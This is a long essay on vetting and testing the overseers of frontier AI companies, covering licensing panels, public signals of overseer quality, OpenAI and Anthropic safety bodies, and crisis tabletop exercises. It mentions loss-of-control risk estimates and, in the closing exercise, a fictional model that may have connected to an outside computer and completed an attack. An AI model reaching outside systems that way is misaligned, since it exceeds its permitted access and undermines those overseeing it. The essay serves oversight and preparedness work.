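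The law could reduce this danger by letting the official refuse someone only for listed failings, such as dishonesty or inability to explain a basic test result, and not for opinions about how fast AI should advance. The FRONTIER Act already has suitable protections for companies that the Secretary of Commerce orders to restrict a model in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary must give reasons in the order, the company can ask for a fast hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, and a court can review it. A refused candidate should have the same rights. Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent officials from blocking a candidate by leaving the file unread.

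Private verifiers may attract better technical staff and adapt faster than a government office. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for relying on licensed private organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's outside audits, though not the whole bill. But the developer would choose the verifier and could replace it, and under the White House accord the auditor's reports go to the board committee. A verifier that assessed the committee's members would be judging people who receive its reports and may influence whether it keeps the contract. Verifiers could safely check facts, such as who attended meetings and which documents members requested, and leave the decision on suitability to someone else.

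Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can run a full assessment of the directors it elects without waiting for a new law. Its trustees know what the board lacks and have no financial stake in the company. But they choose their own successors, so no one vets them. Google, Meta and xAI have no equivalent body. OpenAI's Foundation could assess the commercial company's directors, but the two boards overlap so much that the Foundation's board members would mostly be assessing themselves.

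An industry body would be quick to set up, because the companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. It could write a common questionnaire and pay for training, but it should not decide which candidates pass. The companies share an interest in overseers who rarely stop anything, and if they jointly rejected a critic, that would be hard to distinguish from blacklisting. Crowell & Moring also warn that the meetings may raise competition concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

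In the most workable arrangement, whoever appoints an overseer would carry out the full assessment and record it in a file. A small public panel would check the file, interview the candidate and have a limited time to object on listed grounds. The panel would need members with technical knowledge, experience of vetting and no stake in the companies, and their fixed terms should not all end under the same government. In the meantime, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask OpenAI for such files, since the California memorandum currently requires only that some directors take a yearly course on legal duties.

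### The danger of false assurance

If the assessment were weak, approval by an official panel would make the public trust a safety committee more than it deserves. Suppose 10% of nominees are unsuitable, and the panel detects 60% of those but wrongly turns down 10% of the suitable ones. Of 100 nominees, it would approve 81 suitable people and 4 unsuitable ones, so about 5% of those approved would be unsuitable. If the mistakes are independent, a committee of five approved members would have about a 21% chance of including at least one unsuitable person, compared with 41% without vetting. Vetting would roughly halve the risk, but the panel would turn down nine suitable nominees to remove six unsuitable ones, in a field where suitable candidates are scarce.

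Nobody knows the real figures, and with about 15 candidates a year, estimating them would take a long time. The panel would also never learn how the people it turned down would have performed. It could still test its consistency by giving some old files, with the names removed, to new assessors and comparing their decisions with the original ones. If two groups of competent assessors regularly disagreed about the same file, the panel's approval would be weak evidence that a candidate was suitable.

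The standards that assessors would apply are unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the outside audits and risk tests in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist. Assessors can still test whether a candidate spots a missing control or a sample that is too small, but they can't mark a candidate's view on how much evidence is enough to release a model, because experts have not agreed on an answer. A panel that tried to mark it would mainly select people who shared its opinion.

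It would help if the panel published which documents it read, which conditions it set and which abilities it did not test. Approvals should also expire, because an overseer's knowledge can go out of date as quickly as a verifier's methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. If approvals lasted two years and members had to analyse a new test report at each renewal, the panel would catch those who understood the models when they joined but have not kept up since.

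## What outsiders can tell from the public record

No official panel vets the overseers of AI companies, so investors, journalists, officials and employees have to judge them from published documents. Until recently there were few. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) explains that the leading AI companies had raised almost all their money privately and so avoided the disclosures that a stock market listing requires. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought those disclosures only for its own directors.

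Most outsiders can't tell whether a new model is safe, and they can't watch the overseers whose job is to find out, so they have to judge experts without having their knowledge.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot settle the question alone. That person could look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, and their interests, biases and track records.

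Safety committees explain their decisions in private, so the public record contains few of their arguments. Goldman thought that when experts argue in public, a layperson could notice whether one of them answers the other's objections. He also warned that the quicker and smoother speaker may only be better at debating.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when people follow each other. Suppose a competent committee member approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so each approval triples the odds that a model is safe. If a model had an 80% chance of being safe beforehand, one approval raises it to about 92%, and three independent approvals raise it to about 99%. But if the committee is a chair and two members who always vote with the chair, their three approvals are no stronger evidence than one. An outsider can therefore learn little from a unanimous vote without knowing how the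 members reached their views.

Degrees, prizes and professorships are appraisals by other people. They are easy to check, but each applies to a particular field. Financial interests are also fairly well documented, at least for Anthropic's trustees, who Anthropic says are paid only for their time.

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence for judging experts. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can check on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. The people who oversee AI companies rarely make predictions that outsiders can check this way, and most of their decisions are secret.

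Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, has an unusually open record from his time as chair of the Federal Reserve. In March 2007, he told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained, which turned out to be wrong. The Fed has since published transcripts of its 2008 meetings, so anyone can follow how he changed his mind and what he decided. The transcripts are good evidence of how he acts under pressure, but not of whether he can read a test report on an AI model.

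### Ranking the public signals

A signal is useful if good overseers produce it much more often than poor ones, which is usually true only if producing it requires some sacrifice. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University applies the same idea to companies. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she expects the real test of Anthropic's public purpose to come when pursuing it becomes costly. The table ranks ten signals from most to least useful. The order is a judgement, and a very detailed example of a lower-ranked signal can be more useful than a vague example of a higher-ranked one.

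| Signal | What an outsider can learn from it | How easily someone can stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions taken at personal cost | Whether the person will oppose powerful people | With difficulty, because the cost is real |
| Staff testimony | Whether bad news reaches the overseers and what they do about it | With difficulty for the company, though witnesses may have a grievance |
| Reasoning published before the appointment | Technical knowledge and readiness to change one's mind | With difficulty, because nobody can backdate it |
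| Resignations with a specific reason | What the person would not accept | With difficulty if the reason is specific, easily if it is vague |
| Committee reports | What the committee decided and why | Easily, unless they contain figures that others can check |
| Hours and staff | Whether members can do the work | Hours easily, because members estimate their own; staff less so |
| Outside ratings | The quality of a company's published policies | Fairly easily, by writing policies to suit the rating |
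| Attendance | A minimum of diligence | Easily, by attending and staying silent |
| Biographies | Experience of other jobs | The facts with difficulty, their relevance easily |
| Reasons given for an appointment | What the appointer wants the public to value | Very easily |

Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their board seats as a result. Their decision is strong evidence that they were willing to act, but weak evidence of skill. Paul Christiano risked less when he criticized the industry on joining OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because the OpenAI Foundation had already chosen him.

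Christiano's statement is more useful as published reasoning. He put the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A reader can check whether the two figures fit together. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if nothing has gone wrong by then. A rising risk is consistent with his view that AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. The reader still doesn't know whether 4% is right, but can see that he has thought about the question and can compare his next estimate with this one.

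### Staff who speak and staff who leave

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts in ways that had recently been normal. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that its investigation had found more than the letter described, but declined to argue the matter in public.

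An outsider can't settle this dispute, but can reasonably give extra weight to anything a witness had little reason to concede. One example is the researchers' remark that OpenAI's staff could previously disagree openly, although this also strengthens their complaint by suggesting that things got worse. Neither the letter nor the reply shows what the SSC did next, so a journalist could ask whether any of its members interviewed the three or read the investigation file.

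Resignations vary in the same way. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, quit, complaining that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He was close to the evidence, but he blamed the company's culture, so his criticism doesn't show whether the SSC read his reports well. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies "may not be able to control" what they build, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His warning is about the whole industry, and a layperson can't test it.

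Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 was easier to interpret. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do, according to Time. Leike soon joined a rival, which is a reason to treat his criticism with caution, but an admission from the person being criticized is good evidence that even someone with no technical knowledge can use.

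Anthropic published warm statements from Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson when they left its trust in January 2026. Such statements are nearly useless as evidence that someone left on good terms, because many people who didn't also write them.

Some directors leave without explanation. Jay Kreps stepped down from Anthropic's board in May 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), still showed one vacant seat in October, so older lists of the company's directors are wrong. Anthropic was private in May and did not have to tell the public why he left. Now that its shares are publicly traded, if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, Anthropic must file a description of the disagreement within four business days and attach any letter the director wrote about it. The rule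 does not apply to Anthropic's trustees or to OpenAI.

### Reports, hours, ratings and attendance

A committee's own report could be among the best signals, but the SSC has been quiet. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by September 2026, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He may have been following legal advice, so his silence is not a sign of weakness, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what he said in court.

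Like other US nonprofits, OpenAI's Foundation has to estimate its directors' weekly hours in a yearly tax return. With extensions, the return for 2026 may not arrive until November 2027. Staff numbers are harder to invent than estimates of hours, but people can disagree about them too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. A reorganisation can leave the same people doing the same work, or keep a team's name while moving its best members elsewhere. A dated list of posts and duties would help to settle whether the team remained.

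The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The index is useful for comparing companies' published policies, but it doesn't grade individual overseers, and these grades predate the Hugging Face breach, Christiano's appointment and Anthropic's listing.

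Outsiders may soon have better evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The assessors will not study committees, but if Apollo finds a weakness in a safeguard that the SSC had already accepted, outsiders will have a rare chance to check the committee's work.

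Attendance ranks low because the usual disclosure is crude. A listed company must name directors who attended fewer than 75% of their board and committee meetings. A director with 16 meetings in a year could miss four, including every emergency call, without being named.

### Theranos and the value of famous directors

Most outsiders start with directors' biographies, which can mislead, as Theranos shows. The company claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 its directors included Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired general James Mattis. The board also included Bill Frist, who had been a heart surgeon before he became a senator, and William Foege, who had led the Centers for Disease Control, but none of these directors was a specialist in laboratory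 testing.

Better signals were available. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in the journal *JAMA* that Theranos had published almost nothing for other scientists to check. Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee, had found serious problems with the company's quality checks. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), he told his grandfather, George Shultz, who believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. Carreyrou exposed the company in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own testing machines, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

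In 2007, Avie Tevanian, an earlier Theranos director and former head of software at Apple, pressed for evidence about missed deadlines and sales forecasts. Carreyrou recounts that the chairman told Tevanian that Holmes wanted him to resign. He left, and few outsiders noticed. His background was in software, not medicine, so the knowledge that helped him may have been a general sense of how technical projects go wrong.

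Holmes later held nearly all the votes, so even expert directors might have failed to stop her. Eminent people also have advantages as overseers. They don't need the fee, they have reputations to protect, and a chief executive can't easily damage their careers. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) calls Bernanke a "rare institutional heavyweight". Anthropic's managers know that newspapers around the world would report it if he resigned in protest.

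But a threat to resign is useful only to someone who has noticed a reason to resign. The statesmen on Theranos's board would have lost almost nothing by resigning, yet none did so in protest before the newspaper exposed the company. Famous people who have vouched for a company also have a motive to keep believing in it, because their reputations are at stake. Eminence makes an objection more powerful but does not help anyone find the problem, so it is most valuable on a committee where someone else has the technical knowledge.

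### The reasons Anthropic has given for its appointments

Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called this the standard for trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, and Anthropic added that he would contribute to its economic research. Amodei and Anthropic gave good reasons to hire an adviser, but only Shah's reason concerns checking the company, and it is the hardest to verify.

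The praise for Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist who joined in October, bears more directly on oversight. Kahn reports that Amodei credited him with following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Shah mentioned his experience leading large scientific projects, and Anthropic pointed to his recent writing on how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question. His scientific record, which anyone can check, supports the claim that he will accept a surprising result, but having contradicted other astronomers doesn't show that he would tell a chief executive to postpone a product.

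Anthropic cited the national security experience of the third trustee, Richard Fontaine. The reasons given for the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are more general. Vas Narasimhan is a physician and scientist who, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, work that involves long arguments about risk and benefit. Chris Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors and a senior official in the first Trump administration. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026), Daniela Amodei credits him with helping organisations get technology and governance right "when the stakes are highest", but she does not name an occasion when he did so.

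### A worked comparison

The table below assesses OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's safety and risk committee, and Anthropic's trust against the criteria that follow from overseers' main decisions. "Shown" means that public evidence covers everyone the criterion applies to. "Partly shown" means that it covers only some members, or a closely related ability. Praise from the company does not count unless it includes a checkable fact. The evidence runs to late November 2026, but the SSC's membership beyond Kolter and Christiano comes from OpenAI's 2024 list. That list included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

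| Criterion | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can follow and question a technical risk argument (each member) | Partly shown: Kolter's research, according to OpenAI, and Christiano's, according to Сизов | Partly shown: Narasimhan's work on medicines, according to Anthropic | Partly shown: Stubbs's work in physics, according to Kahn |
| Expert knowledge of AI testing, alignment and computer security (whole body) | Partly shown: Kolter and Christiano, from the same sources; computer security if Nakasone still serves | Unknown | Unknown |
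| Demands information that management has not offered (each member) | Partly shown: Kolter's court testimony on requests for data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Puts the public purpose first and will oppose management (each member) | Partly shown: Kolter's testimony on two requests for delay; criticism by Christiano | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can decide on incomplete evidence (each member) | Partly shown: the same two requests, without published reasons | Partly shown: Narasimhan's record, according to Anthropic | Partly shown: Bernanke's decisions in 2008, in the Fed's transcripts |
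| Has time and can be reached in an emergency (each member) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Knows its legal powers and reporting duties (whole body) | Partly shown: it has used its power to ask for delays, according to Kolter's testimony | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has led an organisation through an emergency (whole body, desirable) | Partly shown: Nakasone, if he still serves | Unknown | Shown: Bernanke, according to Anthropic |
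| Has standing outside the industry (whole body, desirable) | Partly shown: Christiano's government role, according to Raj | Partly shown: careers in medicine and government, according to Anthropic and Bloomberg | Shown: health, security, economics and science, according to Kahn |

Of the 27 marks, two are "shown", 13 are "partly shown" and 12 are "unknown". Both "shown" marks are for the trust, on criteria that are desirable but not essential. The public record does not fully show that any of the three bodies meets even one minimum requirement.

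The public record has the most evidence about the SSC, which has only one "unknown". But four of its marks depend largely on testimony that Kolter gave because Elon Musk sued Altman. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee. Without the lawsuit, the SSC's column would look much more like the one for Anthropic's committee, so the difference between them reflects the lawsuit as well as quality. Narasimhan and Liddell may ask excellent questions every month, but the public has no way to know.

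Time is the only criterion on which outsiders know nothing about any of the three bodies. There are grounds for concern, because Narasimhan runs Novartis, and Shah and Fontaine each lead another organisation. An investor with only one question might ask each of them how many hours they spent on Anthropic last month.

### Critics of the trust's expertise

In its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust is meant to have trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz concluded from the document that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston had noticed the same gap before Stubbs joined, and thought the trust could cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on alignment and loss of control.

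The record supports them. Two of the trust's first members, Christiano and Jason Matheny, had worked on the risks of advanced AI, but both had left by spring 2024. None of the four trustees in late October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Kingston notes in Bernanke's favour that he endorsed a book warning of the danger from superintelligent AI. The endorsement suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that he could find a flaw in a safety test.

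Anthropic could reply that the trust's main task is to choose directors, that governance experience is the right qualification for this, and that trustees can take advice. This reply would be stronger if the directors on the safety and risk committee had the missing expertise, but their public records don't show it either. The trustees themselves must also approve some of the company's risk reports. Anthropic could address the criticism by filling the trust's vacant seat with someone who has tested advanced models.

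### Judging by behaviour and results

Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice for judging a company, because outsiders don't have to rely on anyone's biography or sincerity. They can check whether OpenAI publishes its revised safety framework, whether it keeps its promises to outside assessors, and how often its models break into other people's systems.

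It works less well for overseers. If a company behaves cautiously, the credit may belong to its managers, and an idle committee would look just as good. Outsiders can partly solve this by looking for cases in which the company changed its plans after the overseers intervened. They need to know what management first proposed, what the overseers asked for, what the company then did, and when each happened. Kolter's testimony provides only part of this information.

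### Disclosures that would answer most of the unknowns

Three documents, each a few pages long, would address all 12 of the unknown marks.

| Yearly disclosure | Unknown marks it would address | Main reason to withhold it | A way round the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's meetings, emergency calls and hours, and the body's own staff and budget | 3, on time | Members may object to publishing their hours | Have the body's secretary keep the log, and publish ranges |
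| The number of information requests, delays, conditions and dissenting votes | 4, on demanding information and opposing management | Rivals could work out release plans | Publish a year late |
| A grid of the body's skills, with the evidence for each | 5, on expertise, legal knowledge and experience of emergencies | It may embarrass members or help attackers to target them | Report what the whole body covers, without names |

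The counts would need some explanation, because a committee that asks for no delays may have reviewed only safe models, and one that asks for many may be fussy. Outsiders could still use them to tell an active committee from an idle one. The most useful figure would be the time between staff first learning of a serious incident and someone telling the overseers.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, as loops notes, so before reappointing a trustee, the trust could publish what that person did during the term. The public should also learn of any attempt to dissolve the trust. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, this would take the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. A private threat to do so could influence the trustees long before anyone voted.

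OpenAI has given two reasons for keeping some information private. It says it generally does not discuss individual employment matters, and it reserves the right to ask its outside assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Both are reasonable up to a point. Dismissed employees have a right to privacy, although the three researchers had already published their side, and a report that described an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. Neither reason would justify withholding the number of times a committee met.

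Companies also worry that disclosure would invite lawsuits and discourage frank discussion. Members may stop voicing doubts if a court or a newspaper could later quote them. There is some evidence for this from the Fed, which publishes minutes of its interest rate meetings after three weeks, with the names of those who dissented, and full transcripts after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that once members learned in 1993 that the transcripts would become public, the less experienced ones came better prepared but were less willing to depart from the general view. Publishing every word of a safety committee's meetings could likewise make its members less willing to disagree. Publishing totals a year later would carry much less risk, because nobody could tell who had said what.

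The terms OpenAI has agreed with Apollo could be a model for the rest. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. A safety committee could publish its yearly report on the same terms, with the committee, not management, deciding what to leave out.

Anthropic's public shareholders can ask for these documents at the company's first annual meeting, though the founders have enough votes to defeat a formal proposal. OpenAI has no public shareholders, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware are in the best position to ask. An employee at either company can write to the safety committee about a specific problem, then note how long a member takes to reply and whether the reply contains a question.

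## Testing overseers with exercises before a crisis

Outsiders rarely see a safety committee at work, but whoever appoints its members can give them an invented emergency and watch what they do. The organiser can include a worrying test result in the exercise and see whether anyone asks for it, whereas in a real crisis nobody may ever find out that the committee failed to ask.

### Four kinds of exercise

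The simplest exercise is a discussion of a written scenario, often called a tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes a problem and adds news, known as injects, as people talk. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) suggests three to five participants, who may include board members. A discussion is cheap and soon shows whether members know their powers. But members can say they would read the full test results without having to read them.

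In a timed simulation, members receive incomplete and conflicting reports and must decide by a deadline. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports advice to add obstacles such as failing tools. One consultant's surprise events include a chief information officer getting stuck in a lift. The experts Hurley cites also want the organiser to define success in advance, because otherwise the exercise produces nothing measurable.

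An unannounced call-out tests only whether members are available. The committee's secretary sends an urgent message on a Saturday night and records how long enough members take to join a secure call with the papers open. If a committee of four needs three members to make a decision, and each independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the committee will fail to reach a quorum in the first hour of nearly one emergency in five.

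In a financial rehearsal, members work out what a pause would cost and how the company would pay for it. This tests whether the company could carry out the decision they practise in the other exercises.

### How nuclear plants, airlines and banks do it

US nuclear plants have one of the most explicit systems for scoring emergency exercises. Their operators practise emergencies and report how often staff complete the most important tasks correctly and on time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) lists three such tasks: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, and recommending how to protect the public. A second measure tracks how many of the key emergency staff take part.

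| Measure | Normal oversight | Closer NRC attention | NRC involvement in corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important tasks done correctly, over two years | At least 90% | 70% to 90% | Below 70% |
| Key emergency staff who took part in drills | At least 80% | 60% to 80% | Below 60% |

NRC staff based the 90% and 70% thresholds on inspection reports from 1994 to 1997. They assumed a task had gone well unless an inspector had noted a problem, and counted 51 failures in about 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96%. They estimated the standard deviation at 9.7 percentage points, then set the thresholds one and three standard deviations below the success rate, rounding up.

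The NRC concedes that this was not rigorous. It expected a typical plant to attempt about 120 tasks in two years. If the true success rate is 96% and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a plant's score is about 1.8 percentage points, so a plant that scores 90% is already far below normal. Mistakes often cluster in a single bad drill, which makes scores vary more than this, but the thresholds still look lenient.

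Without the participation measure, a plant could send the same few people to every graded exercise after coaching them through "numerous 'dress rehearsals'". A safety committee is small enough to require every member to take part, but it shouldn't copy the percentages because each failure would change its score too much. If it had eight scored tasks in each of two exercises a year, one failure would give it 94% and two would give it 88%. The score is therefore more useful for finding a weakness to fix than for ranking committees.

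A nuclear plant that performs badly can practise again and add the results to its record. Under an NRC procedure from 2000, such drills should generally take no more than two hours of participants' time. A safety committee could likewise repeat, within a few weeks, the part it failed rather than wait for the next full exercise.

Airlines test people more often. Under the standard US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every year and return to the simulator in between for training or a second check. The checks cover emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. European researchers have developed a way to rate teamwork, leadership and decision-making from what crew members visibly do, such as stating a concern. The people marking a safety committee's exercise can do the same, so they don't have to guess at anyone's character.

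British supervisors expect banks to rehearse their recovery plans, which set out how a bank would raise money or sell businesses in a crisis. These "fire drills" resemble an overseer's work more than a cockpit check does, because senior people have to choose between bad options using uncertain figures. The drills also have no single right answer, so a bank learns more from the problems it finds than from a score.

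### Whether exercises improve or predict performance

The best evidence comes from teams that face the same emergency many times. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital in Bristol, England, that required its maternity staff to practise delivering babies whose shoulders had become stuck. The share of such babies injured at birth fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% afterwards. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but the study measured injuries to real patients, not only the staff's confidence.

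Practice helps less when an emergency comes as a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly. A committee that rehearses one scenario every year may therefore get better mainly at that scenario.

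The closest evidence on whether exercises predict performance comes from assessment centres, whose simulated tasks have a predictive validity of about 0.3. Even that figure mostly reflects supervisors' ratings of everyday work, which may be a poor guide to performance in a crisis.

The NRC checked its drill measure against data from 70 plants and found that it generally picked out those whose emergency preparations were already known to be getting worse. So the measure matches inspectors' opinions, but real nuclear emergencies are too rare to show whether it predicts performance in one, and exercises for safety committees have the same problem.

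### What AI companies and governments have rehearsed

No exercise for the board or safety committee of a leading AI company appears to be public. OpenAI came closest to promising one in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which required the company's internal Safety Advisory Group to call for safety drills at least once a year. The drills would help staff develop default responses to emergencies and test whether those responses held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The board could overrule management's decisions, but the framework gave directors no part in the drills.

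The 2023 text put OpenAI's Preparedness team in charge of running drills. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. Research leaders in the main risk areas now all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company's Frontier Governance Framework describes an incident response plan but doesn't mention drills, so outsiders can't tell who now organises them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed that company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios, but this doesn't necessarily include rehearsing them.

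Some rehearsals do take place. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that its teams work through possible scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Anthropic declined to comment for the same story, which Axios first published. Ya Libnan's version, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), adds that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This planning may prepare the companies for the political reaction to a disaster, but it does not show whether a director would stop a release to prevent one.

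Governments have done more in public. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. RAND, a US research organisation, has run a series in which participants play the president's top security advisers. The first US federal exercise on an AI security incident, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 government and industry experts for four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

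*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games about the future of AI. Facilitators observed that races between developers destabilised the simulated world and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of nations. These observations don't show that players would make better decisions afterwards.

Company directors have also rehearsed AI crises, though not as overseers of AI developers. NACD Northern California's *The Modern Crisis Landscape* describes a simulation for directors from many industries. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) recommends that boards test when staff must escalate a problem, how the responsible committee decides, and whether it keeps adequate records. A safety committee needs all of this, but it could pass these tests by following every procedure and still always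 agree with the chief executive.

### Sharma's test of a 90-day pause

A committee can perform well in a simulation and still find that the company can't afford its decision. In October 2026, Sharma, a member of an international committee on AI standards, proposed that AI boards check three things before a launch.

First, the company should write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot go ahead and explain later. Second, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers, and the effects on cash, financial forecasts and pay. Third, the company should set consequences for anyone who bypasses a safeguard, starting with a prompt report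 to the responsible board committee.

The table works through the delay for an invented company that has already booked most of its computing. All the figures are made up.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Release on time | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Revenue from existing products | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Revenue from the new model | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Computing bills | −11.0 | −9.5 |
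| Pay and other costs | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Refunds to customers | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Extra testing and repairs | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| **Cash after 90 days** | **10.5** | **7.8** |

The delay costs $2.7 billion, which would still leave the company with plenty of cash. But suppose its lenders can demand their money back if its cash falls below $9 billion. If the cash runs down evenly, it reaches that level on about day 64. The safety committee may have a legal right to halt the release for as long as it likes, but in practice it has about nine weeks before the pause causes a financial crisis.

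The board can fix this cheaply if it finds out in time. It could arrange a credit line of up to $2 billion, which would cost $10 million a year at an assumed annual fee of 0.5% on the unused amount. The contract would have to bar lenders from refusing the loan because of a safety pause, since they may become nervous just when the company announces a problem. The board should also check whether staff lose their bonuses if the launch slips, because the people who supply the evidence would then lose money from a delay.

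Sharma emphasizes that 90 days is a stress test, not a standard length for a pause. Such a test can backfire because the chief financial officer normally reports to the chief executive, who may want a frightening figure to use against any delay. Someone independent of management should check the assumptions, and the committee should also see a cheaper version in which the company postpones other training to save computing.

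The proposal does not specify who would punish a chief executive for bypassing a safeguard. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, cannot dismiss Altman. Sharma also asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. An exercise could test this by having the trustees reject a risk report that the board has just approved.

### A three-hour exercise for a safety committee

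The following exercise is for a committee of four to six people at an invented AI company. The company plans to release a model with strong hacking skills in six days. The organiser, who does not work for management, writes the scenario, and an outsider plays the chief executive.

| Time | What members receive | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The rules, and a two-page summary from management that calls the model safe to release | Write down privately the chance of a serious incident within a month of release |
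| 0:20 | An alert: during a test, the model may have connected to an outside computer. The head of security suspects a false alarm | Decide by 0:40 whether to stop the test |
| 0:50 | A report from outside testers: the model completed an attack that it had failed in the company's own tests | Question both groups of testers |
| 1:10 | The chief executive wants approval by 1:35, because a rival will launch next week and a 90-day delay would cost $2.7 billion | Write down a choice privately, then discuss it and vote |
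| 1:45 | A journalist asks about a leaked warning from two engineers. Staff have stopped the test by now, if the committee didn't | Decide whom to inform, and who will speak |
| 2:05 | Management has repaired a fault and wants to restart testing | Set the terms by 2:25 |
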